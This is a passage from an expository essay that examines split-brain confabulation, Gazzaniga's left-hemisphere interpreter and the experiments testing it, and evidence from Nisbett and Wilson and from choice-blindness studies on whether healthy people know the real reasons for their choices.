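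Confabulation is hardest to distinguish from honest inference based on poor evidence. A driver whose car won't start may say that the battery must be flat. The driver may be wrong, but knows that this is a conclusion. A person who confabulates also reaches a conclusion, perhaps by the same reasoning, but mistakes it for direct knowledge of what happened.

| Label | What the speaker believes while answering | What would help to identify it |
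|---|---|---|
| Lie | The answer is false | A motive, or a different answer when there is nothing to gain |
| Guess | The answer could easily be wrong | Asking how sure the speaker is |
| Honest inference | The answer is a conclusion from what the speaker can see | Asking whether the speaker remembers the reason or is working it out |
| Confabulation | The answer reports the speaker's actual reason | The same question, if the speaker claims to remember |

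P.S. could not have been lying to hide the snow scene, because his speaking hemisphere had not seen it. He could still have been bluffing, by claiming to know his reason when he was aware that he did not. Nothing in the accounts suggests that he was, and he replied at once, but a boy who did not want to look foolish might also have answered quickly.

P.S.'s reply, "Oh, that's simple," does not sound like a guess. But his manner is the only evidence that he was confident, because the accounts include no confidence rating. Pinto's group later asked its patients for such ratings after each answer, and P.S. could easily have been asked for them too.

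The evidence can't rule out that the patients were making honest inferences. The 2014 review describes their explanations as rational and plausible given what they had to go on, and compares them to inference to the best explanation, in which a person settles on whatever would best account for the facts at hand. P.S. knew that the cards should match the pictures. He could see his own finger pointing at a shovel, and the only picture he could talk about was a chicken's claw. Cleaning out a chicken shed may have been the best explanation available to him for the shovel.

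His words also fit this reading. He said that a claw goes with a chicken and that cleaning a chicken shed takes a shovel, and both are true. He did not say he remembered choosing the shovel for that reason. He may have thought the experimenter was asking how the cards matched the pictures, since that was the task.

Calling the answer a confabulation therefore assumes that P.S. believed he was reporting his reason. The most useful follow-up would have been to tell him about the snow scene and ask again. Someone who had been making an inference should immediately drop the chicken-shed explanation. If he clung to it, his belief would look more like a delusion, a fixed belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. The review describes a theory by the psychologist Max Coltheart and colleagues that delusions require both an odd experience that calls for an explanation and a failure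 to reject an implausible one. If the right hemisphere does most of the rejecting, a split-brain patient's speaking hemisphere would be good at producing explanations and poor at rejecting them. The standard accounts of the chicken-claw trial do not record how P.S. reacted to the truth.

### TJ and the blocks

A more recent example comes from TJ, the German patient who insisted she felt nothing in her left hand. Bekir and colleagues gave her cubes with red, white and half-red, half-white faces and asked her to copy patterns from pictures, using one hand at a time. She could not even arrange four cubes in a square with her right hand, and kept putting three in a row. After some effort she said there was something wrong with her vision. When she switched to her left hand, she quickly made five of six patterns correctly and built the other as a mirror image.

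Bekir and colleagues suggest that the interpreter may have been at work, though they call the observation anecdotal. Both hands relied on the same eyes, so poor eyesight cannot explain why only one hand failed. But after the operation, the left hemisphere is often poor at arranging shapes, which might well feel like trouble seeing. TJ could have noticed a real problem and made an honest, reasonable, but mistaken inference that her eyesight was the cause.

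TJ's case also differs from P.S.'s because she gave a reason for a failure by the hand that her speaking hemisphere controls, whereas he gave a reason for something his right hemisphere had done.

The comparison between TJ's hands rests on very few attempts, because the researchers stopped the right-hand test after two failures. If her three failures in eight patterns had fallen at random, they would have included both right-hand attempts about 11 per cent of the time (3 cases in 28), so luck is a plausible explanation. NR made all eight patterns with each hand, but his family said he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation. LJ has no scores on this test. The new group of patients therefore adds one suggestive remark by one person.

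### How often patients invent reasons

The standard accounts quote one answer about a shovel and one about a drink. They do not report how many times experimenters asked patients to explain their actions, or how many of the answers were false, correct or "I don't know". Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether the famous answers were typical or the most striking of many.

The command trials also work only if the right hemisphere understands instructions, as P.S.'s unusually did. Bekir and colleagues told the German patients, with their eyes closed, to make gestures such as a fist or a thumbs-up. Among the three with complete cuts, TJ's left hand got 4 of 12 right, though it copied all nine gestures an experimenter demonstrated. LJ's left hand got none of three right, and NR's got five of six. These commands were spoken and the classic ones were written, so the comparison is rough,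 but it suggests that "walk" would have worked with only one of these three patients.

Patients do sometimes admit that they don't know. Macmillan Learning's textbook states that the walking patient does not reply "I don't know", but on the previous page it describes patients nearly doing so. When a patient picks out the unseen spoon by touch and the experimenter says "Correct!", the patient might ask how that was possible, "when I don't know what I saw". The wording suggests a typical reply rather than a transcript, but the behaviour is quite unlike P.S.'s. Bower's profile describes a similar case from 1962, in which W.J. insisted that he could not see flashes of light on his left, even though his left hand pressed a telegraph key every time one appeared. In that account he offers no reason for the pressing.

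One explanation for the difference is that patients invent reasons when they have something to base them on. P.S.'s left hemisphere had seen a chicken's claw, and anyone who finds himself walking can think of a destination. The patient holding the spoon had no picture to talk about. An experimenter could test this explanation by flashing the snow scene alone and asking about the shovel. If it is right, patients should say "I don't know" more often than when the claw is shown too.

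The wording of the question may matter as much. In a talk for Big Think, Gazzaniga recalled that the experimenters would ask, "Well why did you do that?", and the patient would produce a story. The question implies that the patient had a reason and knows it. In ordinary conversation, "I have no idea" is an odd thing to say about something you did five seconds ago. Experimenters could reduce this pressure by asking "Do you know why your left hand chose that?" and making it clear that "no" is an acceptable answer.

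Defenders of the interpreter can reply that social pressure explains why a patient says something but not why the answer seems to satisfy him. Nobody can tell from a quotation, however, whether P.S. was satisfied. TJ's remark is a little more useful, because Bekir and colleagues mention no question that prompted it. But she had been struggling in front of the people testing her, and people often make excuses without being asked.

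### Whether a false reason shows two agents

Under the one-agent model in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited*, P.S. would have seen both pictures and chosen both cards, but been unable to include the snow in his spoken explanation. His answer about the chicken shed would then be a failure of self-knowledge in one person, not proof of two minds, one that knew about the snow and one that had to make something up. People with intact brains also give false reasons for their choices, and we don't conclude from this that they have a second mind.

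As an argument about confabulation, this is hard to fault, and Gazzaniga's own theory supports it. If everyone has an interpreter that explains acts it did not cause, then a single agent can confabulate, so he can't treat the interpreter's mistakes as a sign of two agents. In 1996 he told Bower that the idea that a divided brain gives two kinds of conscious thought "merely leaves us with two systems we don't understand instead of one".

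The one-agent reading has trouble with the snow scene, because P.S. should have been able to say something about it if he was like D.D.C. and D.D.V. The model's supporters could answer that he had the operation only about two years before the book came out, too soon to have adapted as the Amsterdam patients may have, and that patients often miss one of two things shown at the same time. Both points are fair, but in that case the claim that P.S. consciously saw the snow doesn't help explain his answer, which is just what someone who had not seen it would say.

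TJ's denial that she felt anything in her left hand challenges the one-agent reading more directly. But it does not settle how many agents there are, because one agent could lose access to part of what the brain takes in.

Evidence that the right hemisphere had its own account of the shovel would bear more directly on how many agents there were. P.S. was well suited to provide it because his left hand could spell. If that hand had spelled "snow" when the examiner asked why it chose the shovel, while he talked about chickens, he would have given two conflicting reasons for one act, at least one of them correct. Pinto's group could still describe him as a single agent with two ways of answering, but it would have to explain why that agent sincerely gave the wrong reason aloud after giving the correct one with his hand.

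## Experiments on whether explaining belongs to the left hemisphere

P.S. gave his reason for the shovel aloud, and only his left hemisphere could speak, so his answer can't show whether his right hemisphere would also have made up a reason if it could talk. To test whether only one hemisphere explains, researchers have to give both the same problem and let each answer without words, usually by pointing or pressing a button.

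Most right hemispheres do badly on many kinds of test, so a low score on a test of explaining might only reflect a general weakness. The best evidence comes from pairs of tasks in which each hemisphere succeeds at the task the other fails. A general weakness in one hemisphere cannot produce this pattern, which psychologists call a double dissociation.

### Linking a match to a log

Gazzaniga and Smylie (1984), in *Dissociation of language and cognition*, tested two patients whose right hemispheres differed in how much language they had. In the most relevant task, as described in a 2014 review by Nicole Marinsek and colleagues, *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, one hemisphere saw a pair of objects, such as a match and a wooden log. The patient used the hand on the opposite side of the body to point to the picture that showed the result of combining them. The choices were a bonfire,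 a woodpile and a lit cigarette.

This is a good test because picking something related to just one of the objects would often lead to a mistake. The wrong answers include a woodpile, which goes with a log, and a lit cigarette, which goes with a match. Only the left hemisphere could work out the result of combining the objects. The right hemisphere failed with both pictures and words, although it had a large vocabulary.

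Gazzaniga and Smylie concluded that a right hemisphere can have language without the thinking skills that accompany language on the left. But both right hemispheres also did poorly on most of the other simple tasks in the study. Their trouble with the bonfire task may have been one failure among many, so it is weak evidence that the left hemisphere has a special system for explaining.

### Seeing a cause and working one out

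In *Dissociating Processes Supporting Causal Perception and Causal Inference in the Brain*, Roser, Fugelsang and colleagues (2005) found a task on which the right hemisphere did better than the left. They tested J.W., V.P. and six students with intact brains.

The task used an effect that the psychologist Albert Michotte made famous. A ball on a screen rolls up to a second ball and stops as they touch, and the second ball immediately moves off. Most people say that the first ball made the second one move. People are less likely to say this if the first ball stops short or the second ball moves only after a delay. The judgement seems to need little reasoning, and infants are sensitive to such collisions at six months.

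Half the trials showed a true collision. In the rest, there was either a gap between the balls or a delay of 30 to 240 milliseconds. The display appeared on one side of the screen, and the participant used the hand on that side to press a button for "caused" or "moved by itself". These are the percentages of trials on which the patients pressed "caused" in the version with gaps:

| Gap, in ball widths | J.W., right hemisphere | J.W., left hemisphere | V.P., right hemisphere | V.P., left hemisphere |
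|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 41 | 71 | 39 |
| 0.25 | 66 | 42 | 72 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 55 | 44 | 66 |
| 1.25 | 24 | 47 | 44 | 55 |
| 2 | 21 | 53 | 17 | 78 |

The patients' right hemispheres responded roughly as the students did, who pressed "caused" on more than 95 per cent of true collisions and on fewer than 10 per cent of trials with the widest gap. J.W.'s left hemisphere pressed it about half the time whatever the gap. V.P.'s left hemisphere nearly reversed the students' pattern, which guessing is unlikely to explain, though her percentage for each gap is based on only about 18 trials. The version with delays gave similar results. V.P.'s right hemisphere pressed "caused" on 96 per cent of trials with no delay and 6 per cent with the longest, while her left fell only from 68 to 56 per cent.

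The other experiment required participants to work out a cause. They watched a red switch, a green switch and a box that could light up. One switch lit the box when it moved alone, and the other did not. Twice the switches moved together and the box lit. The box therefore lit on two of the three occasions when the ineffective switch moved, so judging by how often they occurred together would lead to the wrong answer. Participants had to use the one occasion when that switch moved alone and the box stayed dark. They then saw one switch and pressed a button to say whether it had turned on the light.

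The students were right 98 per cent of the time, and even two-year-olds had passed a version of the test in earlier research. In the patients, only the left hemisphere could tell the two switches apart.

Roser and colleagues think it unlikely that the right hemispheres failed because they could not remember four events in a row, since J.W.'s hemispheres had done equally well at remembering sequences of four positions in a grid. They also gave J.W. an easier version in which each switch moved once, on its own. In 80 trials on each side, his left hemisphere was right 98 per cent of the time and his right hemisphere 51 per cent.

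That answer deals with memory, but the easy version hardly requires inference, because the participant only has to remember which colour went with the light. A right hemisphere that fails it may be unable to connect the colour with the light at all, which would be a more basic failure than being unable to explain. Misunderstanding the question is a less likely reason, since the same right hemispheres had answered a question about causes sensibly when they saw the balls.

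The left hemispheres' failure with the balls could also have a more basic cause. Roser and colleagues think that the isolated left hemisphere cannot pick up the fine details of a fast movement, so it might know what a collision is but be unable to see whether one has happened. Still, the two experiments together show that judging causes depends on at least two abilities, which are in opposite hemispheres in these patients.

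### Mistakes that a habit of explaining would cause

Two experiments found that the left hemisphere did worse than the right when there was no story to find, or when the story was misleading. This is what we would expect if the left hemisphere is always looking for a story that fits.

In 1992 Phelps and Gazzaniga showed two patients pictures of scenes that shared a theme, and later tested each hemisphere's memory of them. The right hemispheres did well. The left hemispheres scored below chance, because they "recognised" new pictures that fitted the theme. If they had forgotten everything, they would have scored at about chance, so something they remembered must have misled them. Marinsek and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Metcalfe and others as evidence of the same kind of error, and a later study of brain-damaged patients as conflicting evidence.

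They interpret the false memories as the left hemisphere filling gaps to make a coherent story, but the two hemispheres may simply store different things. If the pictures showed a man getting ready for work, the left hemisphere might store that description and the right might store what the pictures looked like. A new picture of the man shaving would then seem familiar to the left hemisphere without its having explained anything.

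In the other experiment, published in 2000, Wolford, Miller and Gazzaniga had two patients play a guessing game. On each trial, the patient guesses which of two things will happen next, such as whether a shape will appear at the top or the bottom of the screen. The order is random, but one outcome is more common than the other.

Suppose the shape appears at the top on 70 per cent of trials. Most people say "top" on about 70 per cent of their guesses, a strategy called frequency matching. Because the order is random, their guesses have no connection with what comes next. They correctly guess "top" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of trials and correctly guess "bottom" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent, which gives 58 per cent in all. Someone who says "top" every time is right on 70 per cent. This strategy is called maximising. For any probability *p* of the more common outcome,

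matching scores *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and maximising scores *p*.

The difference is (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is 12 percentage points when *p* is 0.7 or 0.8.

The patients' right hemispheres had the better strategy, because they maximised while the left hemispheres matched. Gazzaniga's group thinks the left hemisphere matched because it was looking for a pattern in the sequence. Looking for one would be sensible in most of life, where events often follow patterns. Someone who discovers a real pattern can be right every time, while someone who always says "top" will stay at 70 per cent.

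But matching doesn't prove that anyone is looking for a pattern, because a person could match by guessing each outcome about as often as it has already appeared. Maximising doesn't require any understanding of randomness either. It only means repeating the choice that has been right most often, which other species also do.

### Faces, and scans of healthy brains

The guessing result reversed when the stimuli were faces. Miller and Valsangkar-Smyth (2005), in *Probability matching in the right hemisphere*, asked a split-brain patient to guess which of two types of face would appear next. They chose faces because this patient's right hemisphere processed them better than the left. The right hemisphere guessed each type about as often as it appeared, and the left did not.

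This result comes from one patient, but it seriously challenges the claim that only the left hemisphere has an interpreter. If matching is a sign of looking for patterns, the right hemisphere looks for them too. The simplest reading is that each hemisphere looks for patterns in the kind of material it handles well. A defender of the claim could deny that matching is a sign of the interpreter, but would then have to give up the original experiment as evidence.

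Brain scans have not supported the claim either. Miller, Valsangkar-Smyth and colleagues (2005), in *Brain activations associated with probability matching*, scanned 22 right-handed people with intact brains while they played the guessing game, in which "top" came up on 70 per cent of trials. In other blocks of trials, the participants only reported where a shape had just appeared, so that the researchers could subtract the brain activity involved in seeing a shape and pressing a button.

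Eighteen people matched, choosing "top" between 56 and 82 per cent of the time, and four maximised, choosing it between 92 and 97 per cent of the time. On a random sequence, a person who chooses "top" 56 per cent of the time should be right on about 52 per cent of trials, compared with about 69 per cent for someone who chooses it 97 per cent of the time. The participants consistently reported looking for a pattern, although one maximiser said he had realised early on that he should just keep choosing "top".

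Miller and colleagues had expected the matchers to show mostly left-hemisphere activity, but they found much more activity in the right hemisphere. The difference might have come from the effort of remembering recent trials, so they gave ten of the matchers a harder comparison task, in which they had to report where the shape had appeared three trials earlier. When the researchers subtracted the activity measured during this task, the right-hemisphere activity disappeared.

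Miller and colleagues concluded that the right hemisphere had been keeping track of the sequence, and that this helped with the guessing but was not itself the search for patterns. But they found no left-hemisphere activity that they could link to the search. They suggest that the interpreter may always be active, in which case subtracting one task from another would cancel it out. If so, no experiment of this design could detect it. The harder task may also have used some of the same processes as the search for patterns, in which case subtracting it would have removed the activity the researchers were looking for. The scans therefore can't place the interpreter in either hemisphere. Miller and colleagues called the idea of a strictly left-hemisphere interpreter "questionable".

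Paul Corballis, one of Roser's co-authors, had already proposed a "right-hemisphere interpreter" for vision in 2003. In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere is better than the left at mentally rotating shapes, judging the timing of flashes, and seeing illusory contours, which are edges people see where none are drawn. In each task the brain goes beyond the image it receives, much as it does when it sees one ball launch another.

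Whether this is the same thing as Gazzaniga's interpreter depends on what "interpreting" means. If it includes filling in a missing edge, both hemispheres interpret. If it means only giving reasons in words, the claim that the left hemisphere interprets is nearly true by definition, because in most patients only the left can talk. The claim is interesting only if interpreting means something between these two, such as working out causes from events. The switch experiment is the best evidence for that version.

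### Judging by outcome or by intention

Gazzaniga, Miller and others also tested whether the left hemisphere can judge other people's actions on its own. Most people judge an act largely by its intent, so they blame someone who poisons a friend by accident less than someone who tries to poison one and fails. Thinking about another person's beliefs seems to depend heavily on the right temporoparietal junction, an area of the right hemisphere above and behind the ear. The speaking hemisphere of a split-brain patient has lost its direct link to that area.

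*Abnormal moral reasoning in complete and partial callosotomy patients* (Miller and colleagues, 2010) compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut, three with only the front part cut and 22 people with intact brains. All of them gave spoken judgements of stories in which a person's action either did or did not cause harm. The researchers thought the patients with partial cuts might judge normally, because they still had the fibres at the back that link the right temporoparietal junction to the left hemisphere. But all six patients judged mainly by outcome and disregarded what the person in the story had believed.

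The result for the patients with complete cuts fits the idea that a disconnected left hemisphere cannot take intentions into account, but the result for those with partial cuts does not fit so easily. One suggestion is that the right temporoparietal junction also needs input from the frontal lobes, and that the partial cuts disrupted this input. A simpler possibility is that years of severe epilepsy, or the treatment for it, affected the patients' moral judgement. The study cannot rule this out, because its comparison group had not been ill.

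All these judgements were spoken, so the right hemisphere had no chance to give its own. To let it respond, Steckler, Hamlin and colleagues (2017), in *Moral judgement by the disconnected left and right cerebral hemispheres*, showed J.W. wordless plays made for babies. In a typical play, a puppet tries to open a box to reach a toy, while one character helps and another gets in the way. In the harder plays, only the characters' intentions showed which of them was kinder. Sometimes both caused the same result, as when one knocked over a shelf on purpose and the other by accident. Sometimes both failed, so the puppet got its toy despite the unkind character's efforts to stop it, and went without it despite the kind one's efforts to help. J.W. then pointed to the character who was "nicer", using his left index finger in some blocks of trials and his right in others.

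| Hand J.W. used | Easy plays: chose the kinder character | Harder plays: chose the kinder character |
|---|---|---|
| Left (right hemisphere) | 8 of 8 | 20 of 26 |
| Right (left hemisphere) | 2 of 8 | 14 of 26 |

The right hemisphere judged by intention, without help from the left. The method was less strict than usual because the videos were too long to flash to one side, so both hemispheres saw them. The researchers relied on which hand pointed to tell which hemisphere was answering, and they discarded a few trials in which the other hemisphere tried to answer. But any mixing of answers would have made the two hands' scores more alike, so it can't explain the difference.

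J.W.'s left hemisphere picked the kinder character in only two of the eight easy plays. This is surprising because patients in the spoken study had judged by outcome, and outcome alone was enough to pick the kinder character in these plays. Steckler and colleagues suggest that "nicer" need not mean morally better, and that the left hemisphere may not treat a question as a moral one unless the wording makes this plain.

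On one trial J.W. said that girls with blonde hair can't be trusted, and on another that he had made his choice because the box moved most. Steckler and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these were his reasons or stories he made up afterwards. The blonde-hair answer may have been his left hemisphere's accurate report of a bad reason, though it sounds like a typical confabulation. The researchers had varied the characters' appearance so that looks would not give away who was kind. Someone who chose by looks would therefore be right about half the time, as J.W.'s left hemisphere was, with 14 correct out of 26.

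### Forming hypotheses and checking them

Marinsek and colleagues used these experiments, along with research on brain damage, delusions and healthy people, to support their proposal that the left hemisphere forms hypotheses and the right checks them. In their account, the left reduces uncertainty, even at the risk of being wrong, and the right reduces inconsistency, even if that leaves a question open. They describe these as tendencies that may not hold for every person or problem.

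On this account, the left hemisphere's false memories and its search for patterns come from unchecked hypotheses. The account also explains the moral judgements by proposing that the left hemisphere decides early, based on the danger in the story, and does not revise its decision when it learns what the person intended.

In 1996, Deglin and Kinsbourne reported a study of patients having electroconvulsive therapy. The treatment temporarily suppresses activity in one hemisphere, so the researchers could give the same person the same puzzles with each hemisphere suppressed in turn. One puzzle stated that every state has a flag and that Zambia is a state, and asked whether Zambia has a flag. With the right hemisphere suppressed, a patient said yes. With the left suppressed, the same patient replied, "Who knows it, this Zambia", and asked how anyone could expect an answer. In general, patients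 relying on the left hemisphere were faster and more confident than usual, and reasoned from the premises even when these were false. Patients relying on the right questioned premises that were unfamiliar or untrue, and sometimes refused to answer.

Studies of people with brain damage support the same conclusion. In one, patients with damage to the right hemisphere read two sentences that made sense together, one of which was misleading on its own. They had most trouble when the misleading sentence came first, as though they could not give up their first interpretation. Some patients who are paralysed on one side insist that they can still use the paralysed limb. In another study, only those with right-hemisphere damage still overestimated what they could do immediately after trying and failing.

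Two studies by Tsujii and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the theory, and Marinsek and colleagues call them the strongest evidence against it. Tsujii's group used magnetic pulses to disrupt a small frontal area on one side of the brain, then gave participants logic problems in which the valid answer conflicted with what they believed. People's beliefs tend to sway their answers to such problems. If the right hemisphere favours real-world knowledge over logic, disrupting the left side should strengthen this effect. Instead, disrupting the left side removed the effect, and disrupting the right side strengthened it.

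Marinsek and colleagues reply that the right hemisphere may also suppress information that is irrelevant to the problem, including beliefs. But this lets the theory fit either result. Disrupting the right hemisphere could make people ignore their beliefs, because it no longer checks conclusions against reality, or rely on them more, because it no longer suppresses them. To be testable, the theory would have to predict which of these jobs a given problem calls for.

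Split-brain patients present another difficulty, because their speaking hemisphere has lost its main connection to the supposed checker, yet they do not develop delusions. Marinsek and colleagues argue that a delusion also needs a strange experience to set it off, and that these patients have none. But a patient whose left hand undoes the buttons that the right has just fastened is surely having a strange experience. They argue more convincingly that the left hemisphere probably keeps some ability to check its own ideas, which would make the division between forming ideas and checking them a matter of degree.

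The theory predicts that if researchers temporarily suppress a healthy person's right hemisphere, the person will still come up with explanations but accept implausible ones. If they suppress the left, the person should notice inconsistencies but struggle to explain them. The four German patients whose results came out in 2025 could provide a different test, but Bekir and colleagues looked for signs of disconnection and did not test reasoning. The guessing game would suit these patients because it requires only a button press, so even a right hemisphere with little language could play it. Comparing their guesses about positions with their guesses about faces would show whether the strategy depends on the hemisphere or on the material.

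### One system or several skills

If a single system in the left hemisphere did all the interpreting, all the interpretive abilities should be there, but these experiments found some of them in the right hemisphere. The right hemisphere saw that one ball had launched another, judged puppets by their intentions and, if frequency matching is a sign of looking for patterns, looked for patterns in faces. The left hemisphere worked out which switch lit the box but could not tell a collision from a near miss. None of these studies showed that the same process produces false memories, frequency matching and causal inference.

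The best-supported claim is only that, in J.W. and V.P., the left hemisphere was much better than the right at working out causes from a series of events. P.S.'s left hemisphere could talk, but it had not seen the snow and had poor access to what his right hemisphere knew. If it could also reason about causes, that might be enough to produce an answer like his without a separate interpreter.

Even this rests on how two patients explained lights and switches. Testing a theory about how people explain themselves requires experiments in which they explain their own choices and the researcher knows the real cause. J.W.'s remarks about blonde hair and moving boxes come closest in these studies, but the researchers did not know why he had made those choices.

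## Whether people with intact brains invent their reasons

Gazzaniga thinks that people with intact brains also invent reasons all the time, a claim that goes well beyond his patients. In his view, the operation only exposed the habit, because the experimenter knew what had moved the patient's left hand and the speaking hemisphere did not. With healthy people, nobody would be in a position to detect it.

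P.S.'s case shows that a person can give a fluent reason without the relevant facts, but not that people invent reasons when they have those facts. He left the snow out of his answer about the shovel because the operation had kept that picture from his speaking hemisphere, and healthy people have had no such operation.

Gazzaniga can reply that everyone's brain does much that they can't describe. If you ask people for their mother's maiden name and then ask how they came up with it, most will freely admit that it just came to them. People are much readier to give reasons for their choices and opinions, so the argument needs evidence that healthy people get those reasons wrong.

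### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On their account, people asked for a reason look for a plausible cause, using theories they share with everyone around them. This feels like looking inward, but a stranger could use the same theories to explain the judgement just as well.

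Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found their best-known evidence by accident, in a study that had failed to influence shoppers through smell. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

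In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled how often, on average, students gave the target words, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

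These answers are less wrong than they look. If 10 per cent of students would have given the target word anyway, the pairs made no difference to about half of those who gave it. The rest could think of Tide only because they already knew the brand. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the hidden influence may often have been only one of the causes, and that participants may have been right to think something else mattered more.

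People also blamed things that had made no difference. When a power saw ran in the hall during a film, 55 per cent of the viewers said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but it had no detectable effect on the ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. Their studies therefore show that such mistakes happen, but not how common they are. Nisbett and Wilson add that they were no better at predicting what would influence participants than the participants were at reporting it.

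Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position itself may not have caused the choice of stockings, because shoppers may have compared the pairs one by one from left to right. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar, that shoppers habitually hold off in case something better comes along. On this reading, a shopper who denied that position mattered was being honest. If she said she chose the last pair because it felt smoother, she may have been right about her reason, though the pair was not actually smoother.

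*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) takes this objection further, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is what people can introspect on. The distinction is fair, but it defends introspection by making it less useful. It leaves out causes, which are what a shopper wants to know when she wonders why she keeps buying the last thing she looks at.

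### Readers and outside observers

If people explain themselves with shared theories, outsiders with the same theories should explain them equally well. Nisbett and Wilson describe how Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether it mentioned that she had spilled coffee, whether it mentioned that she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.

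The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file estimated the same effects from a brief description. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
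| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where most people know what ought to count, and the observers were just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, replied that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants' ideas about what the experimenter wanted could explain the new data. They also thought the comparison with observers confounded the test. Two people can give the same explanation without reaching it in the same way. For example, a stranger can explain why you pulled your hand off a hot stove as accurately as you can, even though only you felt the heat.

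The design also made self-knowledge hard to detect. Each woman read only one version of the file, so she could not compare her rating with the one she would have given if the applicant had not spilled the coffee. The correlations were between group averages, so they could not show what any one reader knew about her own quirks. Other critics reanalysed the data with different statistical tests and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

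### Defending the wrong photograph

Group results like these cannot show which individuals gave a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to avoid this problem. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

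People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Even counting people who mentioned a swap afterwards, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. People did somewhat better with unlimited time to choose, but were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked less alike.

Most people then defended a choice they had not made. Independent raters found their reasons as confident, detailed and emotional as those people gave for their real choices. Some reasons cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman, so these could not have been the original reasons. Other reasons fitted only the face the person had chosen, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

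Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, and a summary by NEJM Clinician connected it with Gazzaniga's interpreter. The case of P.S. is clearly similar, because in both cases someone explained an outcome that their speaking self had not chosen.

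But the trick also gave people false evidence. The experimenter handed them a photograph as the one they had just pointed to, and they had good reason to believe it was. They may have trusted the photograph over their memory of a stranger's face. If so, they were wrong about which face they had chosen, but they might still have known what they liked about it.

Other researchers have replicated the basic effect. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed 34 per cent of swaps with neutral faces and 18 per cent with sad ones. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) describe replications in various domains in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. Sauerland (2014) notes in *This is the person you selected* that the vast majority of participants in the 2005 study, when told about the procedure, were confident they would have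 noticed such a swap.

How many people notice that their choice was switched depends on when researchers ask. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that adolescents' detection rate was about 10 per cent during the experiment but more than 50 per cent when researchers asked afterwards. Some of them may have noticed at the time and said nothing.

### Noticing without saying so

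*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility with 64 people. On a computer, participants chose one picture from each pair, with colour photographs in one experiment and black-and-white faces in the other. In eight of the 30 trials, the researchers swapped the pictures after the choice. They later revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs. They also measured the size of people's pupils, which widen with surprise.

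| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps people mentioned at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unmentioned swaps people picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |

Pupils widened more after swaps than on ordinary trials, even when people did not mention the swap. Ten people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. Confabulation has to be sincere, and those eight made up reasons for a choice they knew they had not made, so they were only playing along.

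Noticing a swap without mentioning it is a serious problem for choice blindness as evidence about self-knowledge, because the 2005 result depended on people speaking up. But the evidence for silent noticing is weakest with faces, which are closest to the original experiment. People later recognised only 20 of 68 unmentioned face swaps, and some of those were probably lucky guesses, since they also wrongly picked about 9 per cent of the other pairs. Their pupils widened even after face swaps they neither mentioned nor recognised later. They may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or their brains may have registered a mismatch that never became conscious.

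Participants using a computer can also easily blame a wrong key press, as several did. Few people would expect a photograph to change in an experimenter's hand. Grassi and colleagues accept that people may have different reasons for staying silent during a card trick, but they see no reason why people would notice a change without mentioning it only when using computers.

### When people can say what mattered

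In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between options with several visible features, such as homes to rent. Across five studies with 1,144 people, they compared what participants said had mattered to them with what their choices showed.

Each participant made 100 choices between two options, with nine features of each listed in a table. In the standard model, a person gives each option a total value

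V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each *x* is how much of a feature the option has, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is how much the person cares about that feature. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else nothing. A medium-sized home (0.5) with the best kitchen (1) scores 0.575, and a larger home (0.8) with the worst kitchen (0) scores 0.60. The person should narrowly prefer the larger one.

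The researchers worked out which weights best explained each person's choices, then compared these with the weights the person reported. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the average guess was 0.44.

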